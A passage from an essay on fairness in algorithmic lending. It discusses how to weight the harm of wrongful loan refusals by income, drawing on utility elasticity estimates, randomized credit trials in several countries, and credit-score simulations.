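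Hammitt also describes a method that assumes a small reduction in the risk of dying is equally good for everyone. If one person will pay twice as much for it as another, a dollar must be worth half as much to the first. The economists Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman found in 2017 that Americans' willingness to pay for safety rises by roughly 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. Taken at face value, that puts η at 0.6 and the harm weight at only 2.6. But the assumption is doubtful, because an extra year of life may be better for someone who can afford to enjoy it.

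Tax schedules give estimates of η if one assumes that governments try to impose an equal sacrifice of well-being on every taxpayer. If η = 1, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage. If η = 2, it means that when someone with an income of $25,000 pays 5 per cent, someone with $120,000 pays about 20 per cent. More progressive taxes therefore imply a higher η. But legislators have other motives, such as avoiding discouraging work and helping the worst-off more than marginal utility would justify. Hendren (2014), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, instead uses tax schedules to derive weights that measure what it costs the government to deliver one more dollar at each income level. Those costs depend partly on how taxes change behaviour, so they would be a poor measure of the harm an applicant suffers.

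This evidence makes a value between 1 and 2 more plausible than one outside that range, and the happiness surveys support the lower half of it. A harm weight is meant to represent how people's lives go, and the surveys measure that rather than attitudes to risk or delay. A lender that wanted one number could defend 1.3, but it should check whether its decisions would change much at 1 or at 2.

### The values governments use

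Governments face the same question when a policy benefits some people and costs others money. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging such proposals, has for years allowed officials to weight benefits by the recipient's income. Its 2018 edition uses η = 1.3, taken from Layard and colleagues. At that value, a pound to someone with half the median income counts about two and a half times as much as a pound to someone with the median income.

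Britain still supports income weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* defines value for money to include how costs and benefits are distributed between social groups. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the stronger encouragement to use income weights where they are relevant. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* found no major new guidance on distribution between places.

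HM Treasury uses a different η in *Discounting* (2026), which sets out how to compare costs and benefits in different years. If people will be richer in future, a pound will be worth less to them, and how much less depends on η. The document cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but, as of February 2026, assumes 1.0. A bank that used the Treasury's values of η would get a harm weight of 7.7 from one document and 4.8 from the other.

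The US government has withdrawn its support for weighting benefits by income. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, allowed such weights and suggested an η of 1.4. In 2025 the government revoked that version and restored the one from 2003, which, as Hammitt notes, does not endorse weighting. Others can still use weights, and in a report published that November, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) set out to show that many federal agencies and nonprofit organisations could still calculate them.

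### Incomes close to zero

A higher η makes the problem with very low incomes worse. With logarithmic utility, an applicant on $1,000 counts 120 times as much as one on $120,000. The ratio rises to about 500 at η = 1.3 and 14,400 at η = 2. Ramnarayan's upper limit on the harm weight caps these figures, but the choice of limit can matter more than the choice of η.

Suppose a tenth of a group's qualified applicants report no income and the rest earn $25,000. With logarithmic utility, if the lender caps each applicant's weight at that of someone earning $10,000, the group's average weight is 5.5 times that of an applicant earning $120,000. If the lender sets the cap at the weight of someone earning $1,000, the average rises to 16.3 times. This roughly triples the measured harm to the group, although it changes the weights of only the applicants with no income.

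Bernoulli had a better answer than an arbitrary limit, because his formula counted everything a person possesses, including the ability to earn. He remarked that only someone starving to death has nothing in this sense. He thought even a beggar would not give up begging for a few years' takings. People who report no income usually live on savings, benefits, a relative's support or something similar. If a lender credits every applicant with $10,000 of such support, the weight of someone with no income is 13 times that of someone on $120,000, which is large but finite. The weight at $25,000 also falls, from 4.8 to 3.7, so this remedy affects ordinary applicants too.

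### Income as a measure of means

Ramnarayan suggests in a footnote that the problem with unemployed applicants may be a reason to consider more than income. The same problem arises for anyone whose income this year is a poor measure of their standard of living. Blue and Tweeten would have considered wealth, but their survey had not recorded it. They argued that income could stand in for wealth because wealth produces income, though the two match perfectly only if everyone earns the same rate of return. Layard and colleagues left out people under 30 and over 55 because a single year's income is a worse guide to their long-run resources. A lender therefore has the weakest grounds for using these estimates with young and old applicants.

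A medical student living on $12,000 may expect to earn $120,000 in ten years. In the standard economic model, as Hammitt sets it out, people spread their spending evenly over their lives if they can borrow and save freely at the same interest rate and discount the future at that rate. The student would borrow now and repay later, so a dollar would be worth no more to her today than after she qualified. But if banks refuse to lend to her, she has to live on $12,000, and an extra dollar is worth more to her now than it will be later. Her lifetime income would then overstate how well off she is, while her current income may understate it because her hardship is temporary.

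Hammitt concludes that, for people who live on savings, such as retirees, a shorter life expectancy lowers the marginal utility of money. Someone with $200,000 can spend $20,000 a year if the money has to last ten years, but only $8,000 a year if it has to last 25 (ignoring interest). Illness can lower marginal utility further by limiting what people can enjoy, or raise it if they have to pay for their own treatment. A lender that took all this into account would give older applicants less weight than younger ones with the same income, which many people would regard as age discrimination.

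Both studies of well-being used household income, whereas a loan application may record only the applicant's own, a mismatch that a lender could easily miss. A woman who earns $10,000 part-time and whose husband earns $110,000 gets a harm weight of 12 if the lender uses her own income and 1 if it uses the household's. The second is closer to what the surveys measured, unless the couple do not share their money. Prices also matter. *Distributional incidence research*, a study for the British government, devotes a chapter to which definition of income the official weights should use, including whether to adjust for regional price differences.

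### Comparing one person's well-being with another's

These calculations all assume that a gain to one person can be compared with a gain to another. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that science could do this. We can observe that one person prefers tea to coffee, but not that she gets more satisfaction from tea than somebody else does. Robbins told the story of a Brahmin who rejected counting everyone's happiness equally because, he said, he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but he thought that no experiment could refute the claim. On his account, anyone who says that a dollar is worth more to the poor is making a moral judgement, even if it is a reasonable one.

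John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in 1955 that people make such comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes and upbringing. He thought these comparisons could rest on evidence. If two people behave alike and are similar in every relevant way we can observe, we have no good reason to suppose that one feels far more than the other. We rely on the same principle when we believe that other people have minds.

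A lender also does not have to know whether one particular applicant would gain more than another, as Robbins's objection would require, because the harm weight describes the average applicant at each income. Blue and Tweeten said their own results were suited to groups, not individuals. People may differ greatly in how much they get out of money, so that person i has marginal utility kᵢ × y^(−η). If the average k is the same among rich and poor, it cancels when the lender compares two income levels, and the ratio is still 4.8 or 7.7. At η = 1, the difference would disappear only if people on $120,000 were on average 4.8 times as good at turning money into well-being as people on $25,000.

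That claim is hard to believe, but a weaker version might be true. People who care a great deal about money may work harder to get it, and people who have been poor for a long time may have learned to want less. We can test this with surveys only if people use the happiness scale in similar ways. Layard and colleagues defend that assumption with evidence that people's ratings of their own happiness agree fairly well with their friends' ratings of them and with measurements of brain activity. In Germany and Britain, they also compared the same person's answers in different years, which removes any lasting tendency to answer cheerfully or gloomily. Happiness still rose roughly in line with the logarithm of income.

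Hammitt argues that such evidence can inform the choice of weights but cannot settle it, because even for one person there is no objective way to tell whether the step from 5 to 6 on the scale is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Giving every applicant the same weight does not avoid this difficulty. Blue and Tweeten observed that anyone who judges policies by their effect on national income, whoever receives it, already assumes that a dollar does everyone the same amount of good. A lender also compares people's well-being when it defends equal false negative rates as equal harm.

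## Whether a loan is worth more to a poorer applicant

Because borrowers have to repay their loans, an applicant who is refused $5,000 loses only what they would have gained after repayment, compared with their best alternative. Estimates of η describe how much a dollar is worth at different incomes, not how many dollars a refusal costs. If a refusal costs richer applicants more dollars, it might hurt them just as much as poorer ones.

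### How the harm depends on income

Let g(y) be the net gain, in money, that a qualified applicant with income y would get from the loan over the next best option. As long as g is small compared with income, the harm weight is that gain multiplied by the marginal utility of money:

ψ(y) = g(y) × y^(−η).

The ratio of 4.8 between applicants on $25,000 and $120,000 came from assuming that g is the same for both. Suppose instead that it grows with income according to g(y) = c × y^k, where c is a constant and k is the percentage by which the gain rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Then

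ψ(y) = c × y^(k−η).

The harm weight falls with income only if k is smaller than η. If k equals η, every refusal does the same harm regardless of the applicant's income. If k is larger than η, refusing the richer applicant does more harm.

The table shows what this means if an applicant on $25,000 would gain $500 from a loan.

| k | Gain at $120,000 | Harm at $25,000 (harm at $120,000 = 1), η = 1 | Same, η = 1.3 | Same, η = 2 |
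|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $500 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 23.0 |
| **0.5** | $1,095 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| **1** | $2,400 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| **1.3** | $3,842 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **1.5** | $5,258 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

With logarithmic utility (η = 1) and gains proportional to income (k = 1), refusal hurts everyone equally, since each applicant loses the same percentage of income. A lender that wrongly refuses 20 per cent of each group then satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized financial impact, even though a dollar is worth 4.8 times as much to the poorer applicant.

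A modest change in k can affect the result as much as the full range of disputed values of η. Suppose η = 1.3 and the lender wrongly refuses 20 per cent of the richer group. Equal harm then requires a wrongful refusal rate in the poorer group of 2.6 per cent if k = 0, but 12.5 per cent if k = 1.

### What determines the gain

Ramnarayan defined ψ for a loan of fixed size, but people with higher incomes tend to borrow more. Suppose a bank lends every customer a fifth of their annual income, and each borrowed dollar leaves the customer 10 cents better off after interest. A customer earning $25,000 borrows $5,000 and gains $500, while one earning $120,000 borrows $24,000 and gains $2,400. This is the case k = 1. If the bank used weights meant for a fixed-size loan, it would overstate the harm to the poorer customer relative to the richer one by a factor of 4.8. The fixed-size assumption suits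 a lender that offers everyone the same small loan much better than a mortgage bank.

The interest rate matters because the borrower gains only what is left after repaying the loan with interest. If $1,000 borrowed for a year brings in $1,300, the borrower keeps $200 at 10 per cent interest but only $50 at 25 per cent. Lenders often charge poorer applicants more because more of them default, and even those who repay are charged the higher rate. If the poorer applicant pays 25 per cent and the richer one 10 per cent, the richer one gains four times as much from the same use of the money, which cancels most of the 4.8-fold difference in what a dollar is worth. At 35 per cent, a borrower who repays in full loses $50 and would have been better off without the loan, so the harm weight is negative, which Ramnarayan's definition does not allow.

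Access to other credit usually has the opposite effect. If the lender would have charged 10 per cent but another bank offers the same loan at 12, being refused costs the applicant $20. It costs $150 if the only alternative is a moneylender who charges 25 per cent, and $200 if there is no alternative. Richer applicants are more likely to have savings, a credit card or a house to borrow against. If a refusal costs the richer applicant $20 and the poorer one $200, with logarithmic utility it hurts the poorer one 48 times as much.

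Richer applicants may also have better opportunities to invest a loan. Someone who owns a well-run shop may make more from $1,000 of extra stock than someone who sells snacks from a tray.

A loan can also be worth having when it earns nothing, because a borrower may need the money more when the car breaks down than when the repayment is due. Suppose a household normally spends $2,000 a month but can spend only $1,000 this month. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much now as it will be next month. If the household borrows $100 now and repays $120 next month, it gains about 100/1,000 − 120/2,000 = 0.04 units of utility, as much as it would gain from an $80 gift in a normal month. A household with savings would not have had to cut its spending as much, so it would gain less from the loan.

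Researchers cannot work out from theory alone how these influences balance, and k may vary with income. They have to observe what loans do for people.

### Random approval in South Africa and the Philippines

Comparing borrowers with rejected applicants is misleading, because lenders pick applicants with better prospects. Several lenders have avoided this problem by approving some applicants at random. Their trials mostly involve borderline applicants, who are the ones affected when a lender moves its approval threshold. *Profits and Social Impacts* (2026) uses such trials to compare a lender's profits with the benefits to borrowers.

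For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that lent to the working poor. Between September and November 2004, its loan officers picked out 787 first-time applicants whom they had rejected but did not consider hopeless. A computer then randomly selected 325 of them for the officers to approve, but the officers, who had a financial incentive to avoid bad loans, approved only 53 per cent of those selected. The median loan was $127, or about 40 per cent of the borrower's gross monthly income. The annual percentage rate (APR) was about 200 per cent. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470 in four monthly instalments.

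Interviewers who did not know about the experiment surveyed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later. Applicants the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the others. They were also 6 points less likely to report that someone in the household had recently gone hungry, and 7 points more likely to live above the poverty line. Karlan and Zinman suggest that the loans helped people keep their jobs, for example by paying for transport to work. Across all outcomes, including health and state of mind, the average improvement was 0.07 standard deviations. For a single outcome, an improvement of that size would move a typical person past about 3 per cent of the others. Since only about half of those selected received a loan, the effect on borrowers was roughly twice as large.

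These gains are surprisingly big for such expensive loans, and the lack of alternatives probably helps to explain them. The rejected applicants did not simply borrow elsewhere, since those selected took out 28 per cent more loans in total than the others. However, the survey data on borrowing are unreliable, because half of the people known to have borrowed from the lender reported no loans.

Karlan and Zinman also divided the applicants at the median income. The average improvement was 0.069 standard deviations in the poorer half and 0.049 in the richer half. These estimates would make a refusal about 1.4 times as harmful to a poorer applicant, but the margin of error is several times larger than the difference, so the data are compatible with equal harm and even with greater harm to the richer half. The range of incomes was also narrow, and the median in the households surveyed was about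 $340 a month, so the comparison was mostly between poor people and slightly less poor people. The average also gives every outcome the same weight, so sending someone to university counts as much as keeping a job.

Results for subgroups in a trial this small can be unreliable. In Karlan and Zinman's analysis, the loans significantly worsened mental health among women but not men. But according to *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, the loans had no significant effect on women's mental health, while men felt more stress but had fewer symptoms of depression.

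Karlan and Zinman also ran a larger trial near Manila, which they describe in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2010). The bank gave small business owners a credit score from 0 to 100, and its software randomly approved those in the middle range with a probability of 60 or 85 per cent. It approved 1,272 of these 1,601 borderline applicants. Most were women, and many ran small grocery stores. The median loan was 10,000 pesos ($220), or about 37 per cent of the borrower's net monthly income. Loans lasted 13 weeks at an APR of about 60 per cent.

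The following table gives the effect of being selected for approval, with 95 per cent margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. The profit figures exclude the highest and lowest 1 per cent of reports.

| | Above-median income | Below-median income |
|---|---|---|
| **South Africa: average of all outcomes (standard deviations)** | +0.049 (± 0.078) | +0.069 (± 0.080) |
| **Manila: borrowing from formal lenders (pesos)** | +1,968 (± 3,045) | +3,006 (± 1,855) |
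| **Manila: monthly business profit (pesos)** | +4,488 (± 4,343) | +126 (± 4,241) |

The Manila estimates count against the premise that loans do more for the poor. Monthly profit rose by about 23 per cent of the average among richer owners and by less than 1 per cent among poorer ones, though the poorer owners' borrowing appears to have increased more. Karlan and Zinman infer that poorer owners may have had less profitable uses for the money in their businesses, or more pressing uses for it at home. With logarithmic utility, a richer owner loses more well-being from a refusal if the lost profit is a larger share of income, and here it was much larger. But the difference between the two halves' profit gains is about 4,400 pesos, with a margin of error of about 6,100, so it could easily be due to chance.

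Business profit is also an incomplete measure of how a family is doing. Total household income did not detectably rise, perhaps because borrowers' relatives worked less outside the family business. On an index of nine measures, including optimism, worry and satisfaction with life, people selected for loans scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those not selected. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100.

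The trial also raises a problem for weights based on income alone. Men's profits rose by about 7,400 pesos a month and women's by about 2,600, although the difference was not statistically significant and the survey reached only 165 men. If the difference is real, a man and a woman with the same income would lose different amounts from a refusal. Ramnarayan's ψ would give them the same weight unless the lender added other characteristics. Adding sex would give women less protection because they make less money from their loans, which few people would call fair.

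### Small loans by mobile phone

A harm weight is supposed to measure well-being, which a trial in Nigeria measured more directly than profits can. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) studied an app that lends small sums for about a month. The lender ignored the credit scores of a random half of the 46,937 applicants and approved any of them who did not appear to be a fraud. The others had to meet the usual threshold. The lender also randomly set the maximum size of the first loan between about $3 and $36. Interest was 15 to 22 per cent a month.

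An earlier version of the study, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), gives detailed results for 1,618 people interviewed by phone after about three months. Among applicants with scores below the threshold, automatic approval raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because people reported fewer symptoms of depression, but it had no detectable effect on their income, spending or savings. Someone who estimated the harm of a refusal from lost income alone would have missed the effect on well-being.

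Being offered a larger loan made no detectable difference to well-being. This suggests that people benefited from being able to borrow at all, perhaps because they could meet an urgent expense without asking relatives, or because they knew they could borrow again. If so, the argument that richer people gain more because they take out bigger loans does not apply here. It may still apply to loans for cars or houses, where a loan one-tenth the size provides less than a tenth of the benefit.

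These results have two weaknesses. Borrowers had not yet repaid 46 per cent of the money when they were interviewed, so many had enjoyed the loan but not yet felt its full cost. The analysis also covers fewer than 4 per cent of the people in the trial. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in who took part, but could not correct for differences they did not observe.

The evidence on poorer applicants is only suggestive. Approval raised well-being by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations among people with work and 0.40 among the unemployed, which would make a refusal 1.7 times as harmful to someone without a job. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.27 to 0.60, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

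Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, found much larger financial benefits in Kenya, where a lender randomly approved some applicants whom its model would have rejected. Borrowers' reported monthly income rose by 20.8 per cent relative to similar people who did not get a loan. They were also 23.5 per cent more likely to have work, and data from their phones showed that they travelled to more cities. If loans raised everyone's income by the same percentage, k would equal 1, and all refusals would be equally harmful under logarithmic utility. But the 20.8 per cent is an average over all borrowers, so it does not show whether poorer borrowers gained the same percentage as richer ones.

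This result is also less reliable than one from a random trial normally is. The lender approved people at random, but it recorded their later income only if they applied for another loan. People who return to a lender may differ from those who don't, and they have a reason to exaggerate their income. Chen and colleagues matched borrowers with rejected applicants who had similar scores and application dates. They also checked some results against data the app collected whether or not people reapplied. The results were similar, but those data covered movements and money transfers, not reported income.

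Chen and colleagues found some evidence that the benefits were greater for people without a credit bureau score, who have fewer places to borrow, and for people who wanted the money for a business. Both findings fit the formula, since a loan is worth more to someone with no alternative and to someone with a profitable use for it. They have opposite implications for k if richer applicants tend to have both more alternatives and better investments. Benefits were also greater for people who borrowed more, unlike in Nigeria. But the Kenyan lender did not assign loan amounts at random, and people whose finances were improving may have been able to borrow more.

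Some evidence on such loans is less encouraging. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) reviewed eight studies, but only three, including the Nigerian trial, gave rigorous results on welfare. Another of the three compared Kenyans just above and just below the score needed for M-Shwari, a popular mobile loan. After a setback such as an illness or a lost job, those just above the cutoff were 6.3 percentage points less likely to give up some expense. Their total spending, savings and assets did not detectably change. The third study, in Malawi, where the average loan was only $1.25, found small effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero.

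Robinson and colleagues conclude that the average effects are neither very good nor very bad, and that the studies were too small to show who benefits most. Borrowers tended to be better off and better educated than other people in their countries, so the evidence includes few very poor people.

The Malawian study suggests that people who can repay a loan do not always benefit from it. About 47 per cent of borrowers repaid in full but late, and the lender could charge them a fee of 12.5 per cent for each 15 days of delay, up to three times. Only about a third of borrowers knew that late fees existed. Some of these late payers would count as qualified applicants even though they might have been better off without the loan.

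Nielsen, Spaven and Meckler (2026) also warn against generalising about loans, in a much broader review. *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* draws on 405 studies of lending to people with low incomes and was written for CGAP, a partnership that works to widen access to finance. CGAP's full report describes credit as "a high-variance financial tool" whose effects depend on the borrower, the design of the loan and what it pays for. A harm weight based on income reflects only some of the differences between borrowers, and neither the loan's design nor its use.

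### Evidence from rich countries

All of these trials took place in countries where typical incomes are far below $25,000. American evidence is closer to Ramnarayan's example, but it comes from lenders who did not approve or refuse applicants at random.

Sewaid (2021) examined 198,984 loan requests by 92,382 people on an American website where individuals lend to one another. After an unsuccessful request, self-employed people were 22 per cent more likely to give up self-employment and take a job. The increase was 31 per cent for people in the lowest tenth of incomes and 13 per cent for those in the highest. This is consistent with a refusal disrupting poorer people's lives more. But people whose businesses are failing are probably more likely both to be turned down and to look for a job, and that may be especially true of those with low incomes. Giving up a business is also not always a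 loss, since a job may pay better.

Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues, in *Business Microloans for U.S. Subprime Borrowers*, dealt with the first problem by comparing new businesses just above and just below a lender's automatic cutoff, which should be nearly identical apart from the loan. Those that received one were far more likely to survive, earned more revenue and created more jobs. The loans improved survival more for owners with more education and for owners with less management experience. Educated people and experienced managers both generally earn more, so the first result suggests that the gain may rise with income and the second suggests that it may fall.

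Both studies concern people who run businesses, so they are of little help to a bank estimating the harm of refusing a car loan to a nurse or a shop assistant.

### Borrowers who would repay and borrowers who would not

Equal opportunity and equalized financial impact both concern qualified applicants, the people who would repay. The random trials estimate something different, because a lender that approves borderline applicants also lends to people who will default. If r is the share of borrowers who repay, then

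average effect = r × effect on those who repay + (1 − r) × effect on those who do not.

A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, so only a loan's effect on those who repay corresponds to its harm. In South Africa, borrowers had repaid 71.5 per cent of the borderline loans in full by May 2005, and the average effect on people who received a loan was about 0.14 standard deviations. If the loans had no effect on those who defaulted, the average gain to those who repaid was 0.20 standard deviations. That gain would be 0.28 if defaulters lost 0.20, and 0.12 if defaulters gained 0.20 because they kept some of the money.

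Averaging repayers and defaulters together can also distort comparisons between rich and poor. Suppose a trial finds an average gain of 0.14 in both groups, but 80 per cent of the richer borrowers repay and only 60 per cent of the poorer ones do. If each defaulter loses 0.10, those who repay gain 0.20 in the richer group and 0.30 in the poorer group. A wrongful refusal would then do 50 per cent more harm in the poorer group, even though the average effects are equal. The distortion would be reversed only if defaulters gained more than the average of 0.14 from their loans.

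Researchers cannot solve this by leaving the defaulters out. They know which borrowers defaulted, but not which of the people who did not get loans would have defaulted, so they have no matching group for comparison. Credit scores did not help to identify likely repayers in the South African trial. Among the borderline borrowers, 75 per cent of those with lower scores repaid in full, compared with 68 per cent of those with higher scores.

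The average probably understates the harm of a false negative, because whether people repay depends partly on how much the loan helps them. Someone who uses it to repair a car and keep a job has wages to repay it from, while someone whose new business fails may not. Those who repay therefore include many of the people the loan helped most. If repayment depends more on the loan's benefit among poorer borrowers, who have fewer savings to fall back on when a loan doesn't help, the average understates the harm most for them.

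## Loans that cannot be repaid

Lenders cannot tell exactly which borderline applicants would repay, so a lender that wants fewer false negatives must also approve some people who will default. In the earlier example, cutting the poorer group's false negative rate from 20 to 4.2 per cent meant approving another 158 of its 1,000 qualified applicants. If 60 per cent of the newly approved people repay, the lender has to make about 263 extra loans to reach those 158, and the other 105 borrowers default. The extra loans leave the group worse off overall if a default harms a borrower more than 1.5 times as much as a repaid loan benefits one.

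Ramnarayan thought that false positives, which are loans to people who then default, might hurt poor people unusually badly by trapping them in a cycle of debt. He did not know whether the harm generally rises, falls or stays the same as income increases. Equalized financial impact counts only false negatives, so a lender can satisfy it even if defaulting on its loans ruins members of the group that the criterion favours.

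### A threshold that counts the borrower's interests

In a simple case from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a bank earns the interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. On a loan of $50 at 20 per cent interest, the bank gains $10 or loses $50, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 50/60, or 83 per cent.

To count the borrower's interests too, let π be the lender's gain from a repaid loan and ℓ its loss from a default. The borrower gains b by repaying or loses d by defaulting, both compared with not getting the loan. W is the weight on a dollar gained or lost by the borrower, relative to a dollar gained or lost by the lender. If the applicant repays with probability p, the expected benefit of the loan to both sides together is

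p(π + Wb) − (1 − p)(ℓ + Wd).

This is at least zero when

p ≥ (ℓ + Wd)/(π + ℓ + W(b + d)).

If W is 0, the right-hand side is ℓ/(π + ℓ), the lender's break-even point. As W grows, the right-hand side moves towards d/(b + d), the chance of repayment at which the borrower breaks even. More weight on the borrower therefore lowers the threshold only if the borrower breaks even at a lower chance of repayment than the lender, that is, if d/b is less than ℓ/π.

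The thresholds below use invented numbers. The lender and the borrower each gain $10 if the loan is repaid, and the lender loses $50 if it is not. A weight of 4.8 means that a dollar is worth 4.8 times as much to the borrower as to the lender. With logarithmic utility, this is the weight for a borrower with an income of $25,000 if a dollar counts as much to the lender as to someone with an income of $120,000.

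| Borrower's loss from default | W = 0 | W = 1 | W = 4.8 | Borrower's break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$20** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| **$50** | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **$80** | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

When default costs the borrower $20, the lender should accept more risk for poorer applicants, as Ramnarayan would expect. It would lose about $7 on average on each loan to an applicant at the 0.72 threshold, and someone would have to cover that loss. When default costs $80, a lender that maximises profit already lends too much, and the case for refusal is stronger for poorer applicants. An applicant with an 85 per cent chance of repaying earns the lender $1 on average but can expect to lose $3.50 by borrowing.

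Diminishing marginal utility can itself reverse the argument. Each dollar of a large loss hurts more than the one before, especially for people with little money. Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 or costs it $5,000, and leaves the borrower $1,000 richer or $4,500 poorer. In dollars, the borrower's loss is 4.5 times the gain, less than the lender's ratio of 5. In logarithmic utility, the loss is 4.6 times the gain for someone on $120,000 but 5.1 times for someone on $25,000. Counting the borrower's interests would then slightly lower the threshold for the richer applicant and slightly raise it for the poorer one.

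### Credit scores after lending

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed how the same conflict affects whole groups by modelling how credit scores change after a bank decides whom to lend to. In the simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. An applicant who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of 75p − 150(1 − p) points, which is negative when p is below two thirds.

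Suppose a group has 600 applicants, 100 each with a 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 per cent chance of repaying. The table shows what happens to the whole group as the bank lowers its threshold.

| Approval threshold | Approved | False negative rate | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 100 | 77% | +8.8 |
| **80%** | 200 | 56% | +13.8 |
| **70%** | 300 | 38% | +15.0 |
| **60%** | 400 | 23% | +12.5 |
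| **50%** | 500 | 10% | +6.3 |
| **40%** | 600 | 0% | −3.8 |

Once the bank lends to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, the group's average score stops improving, even though the false negative rate keeps falling. If the bank approves everybody, it makes no false negatives but leaves the group worse off than if it had made no loans.

Liu and colleagues ran their simulations for black and white borrowers on the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity raised it by about as much as unrestricted profit-seeking did. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit, none of the three policies lowered the average. Such a bank lends only to people with at least a 91 per cent chance of repaying, so it can lower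 its threshold a long way before its loans start to hurt borrowers.

Equal opportunity did well here because it did not require the bank to lower its score cutoff as far as equal approval rates did. But Liu and colleagues proved that it can also lower a group's average score, especially if the group is small. A bank that must equalize false negative rates between two groups would rather make some bad loans to the small group than turn away many profitable customers in the large one. Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone, if the bank already rejects a smaller share of qualified applicants in that group.

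The policies they compared did not include equalized financial impact. It would usually require a lower false negative rate in a poorer group than equal opportunity does, so the bank would have to lower that group's threshold further. That would help the group if the threshold had been very strict to begin with, and could hurt it otherwise. Extra lending is also safer if the bank underestimates how well a group repays, because people just below the threshold are then more likely to repay than the bank thinks.

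The 75-point rise and 150-point fall are assumptions, and a credit score does not measure well-being. The simulations also leave out any direct harm from being refused a loan. A qualified applicant who is refused only misses a 75-point gain, whether the loan would have paid for a holiday or saved a job. Liu and colleagues note that the model can include this harm, which would make generous lending look better.

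A bank may also gain from lending to people it would normally refuse. Suppose it gains $10 on a loan that is repaid and loses $40 on one that is not, so that it breaks even on an applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If she repays, her chance of repaying a second loan rises to 85 per cent, and the bank can expect to make $2.50 on it. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Approving her now therefore adds 0.8 × $2.50 = $2 in expected future profit.

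Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, proved a general version of this result and tested it on the same credit data. They compared policies that gave different weights to fairness, evaluating each on the population of borrowers that resulted from it. When the bank's costs came only from the loans it made, policies that gave fairness little or no weight did worse than some fairer policy, which was at least as good on both the bank's costs and the fairness measure and strictly better on one of them.

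Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the bank's gain does not prove that borrowers benefit. If the bank judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions, it can appear to improve because borrowers have become worse off. For example, if a default lowers someone's chance of repaying from 60 to 20 per cent, the bank's chance of making a mistake falls from 40 per cent when it approved them to 20 per cent when it now refuses them.

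False negative rates can mislead in a similar way when refusals damage people's finances until they could no longer repay. Those people stop counting as qualified, so later refusals stop counting as false negatives. Equalized financial impact has the same weakness over time because it also considers only people who would repay. A lender could therefore reduce a group's measured harm by making its members less able to repay.

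### Two cases against lending more

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, give an example in which approving fewer people seems to help a disadvantaged group. A bank approves 80 per cent of mortgage applicants in each of two groups. In the standard group, 95 per cent of approved applicants repay, compared with 90 per cent in the protected group. Fadina and Schmidt value a repaid mortgage at 310,000 to the borrower, a default at 160,000 and a refusal at 190,000, based mainly on house prices and rent over ten years. The average value per applicant is then 280,000 in the standard group and 274,000 in the protected group, despite the equal approval rates.

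They conclude that the bank could close this gap by cutting the protected group's approval rate to 60 per cent. The calculation is mistaken. It assumes that 72 per cent of the group still get a mortgage and repay it, which is impossible if the bank approves only 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of approved applicants repay whatever the approval rate, the group's average is

190,000 + 105,000 × approval rate.

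Cutting the rate to 60 per cent would lower the average to 253,000. To close the gap, the bank would have to raise the rate to about 86 per cent.

On these figures, default harms borrowers too little to justify refusing many applicants. A borrower gains 120,000 by repaying and loses 30,000 by defaulting, so a mortgage is worth having for anyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of repaying. Even that loss comes from inconsistent accounting. Fadina and Schmidt subtract the buyer's initial capital of 90,000 from the value of the house, but add it to the savings of someone who never buys. If they had treated it consistently, a borrower who defaulted would end up 60,000 better off than someone the bank had refused.

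A lower approval rate can still help a group when default is harsher. If default left a family with nothing instead of 160,000, applicants with less than a 61 per cent chance of repaying would do better without a mortgage, so refusing them would raise the group's average. The bank would have to refuse those applicants in particular, because random cuts would mostly take mortgages from people who would benefit. Fadina and Schmidt also recommend making default less damaging, and the error does not affect that advice. If every defaulter kept another 50,000, the gap between the groups would shrink from 6,000 to 4,000.

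Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, relies on a more alarming case, in which researchers made a mortgage model approve black applicants and others at nearly the same rate, and false positives rose by 362 per cent. Buijsman infers that many of the black applicants, possibly more than half, would end up in debt, and that the policy probably harmed them on balance. Buijsman concludes from this case and the credit score simulations that false positives affect borrowers' welfare most, so a lender that cares about the worst-off should prioritise reducing them.

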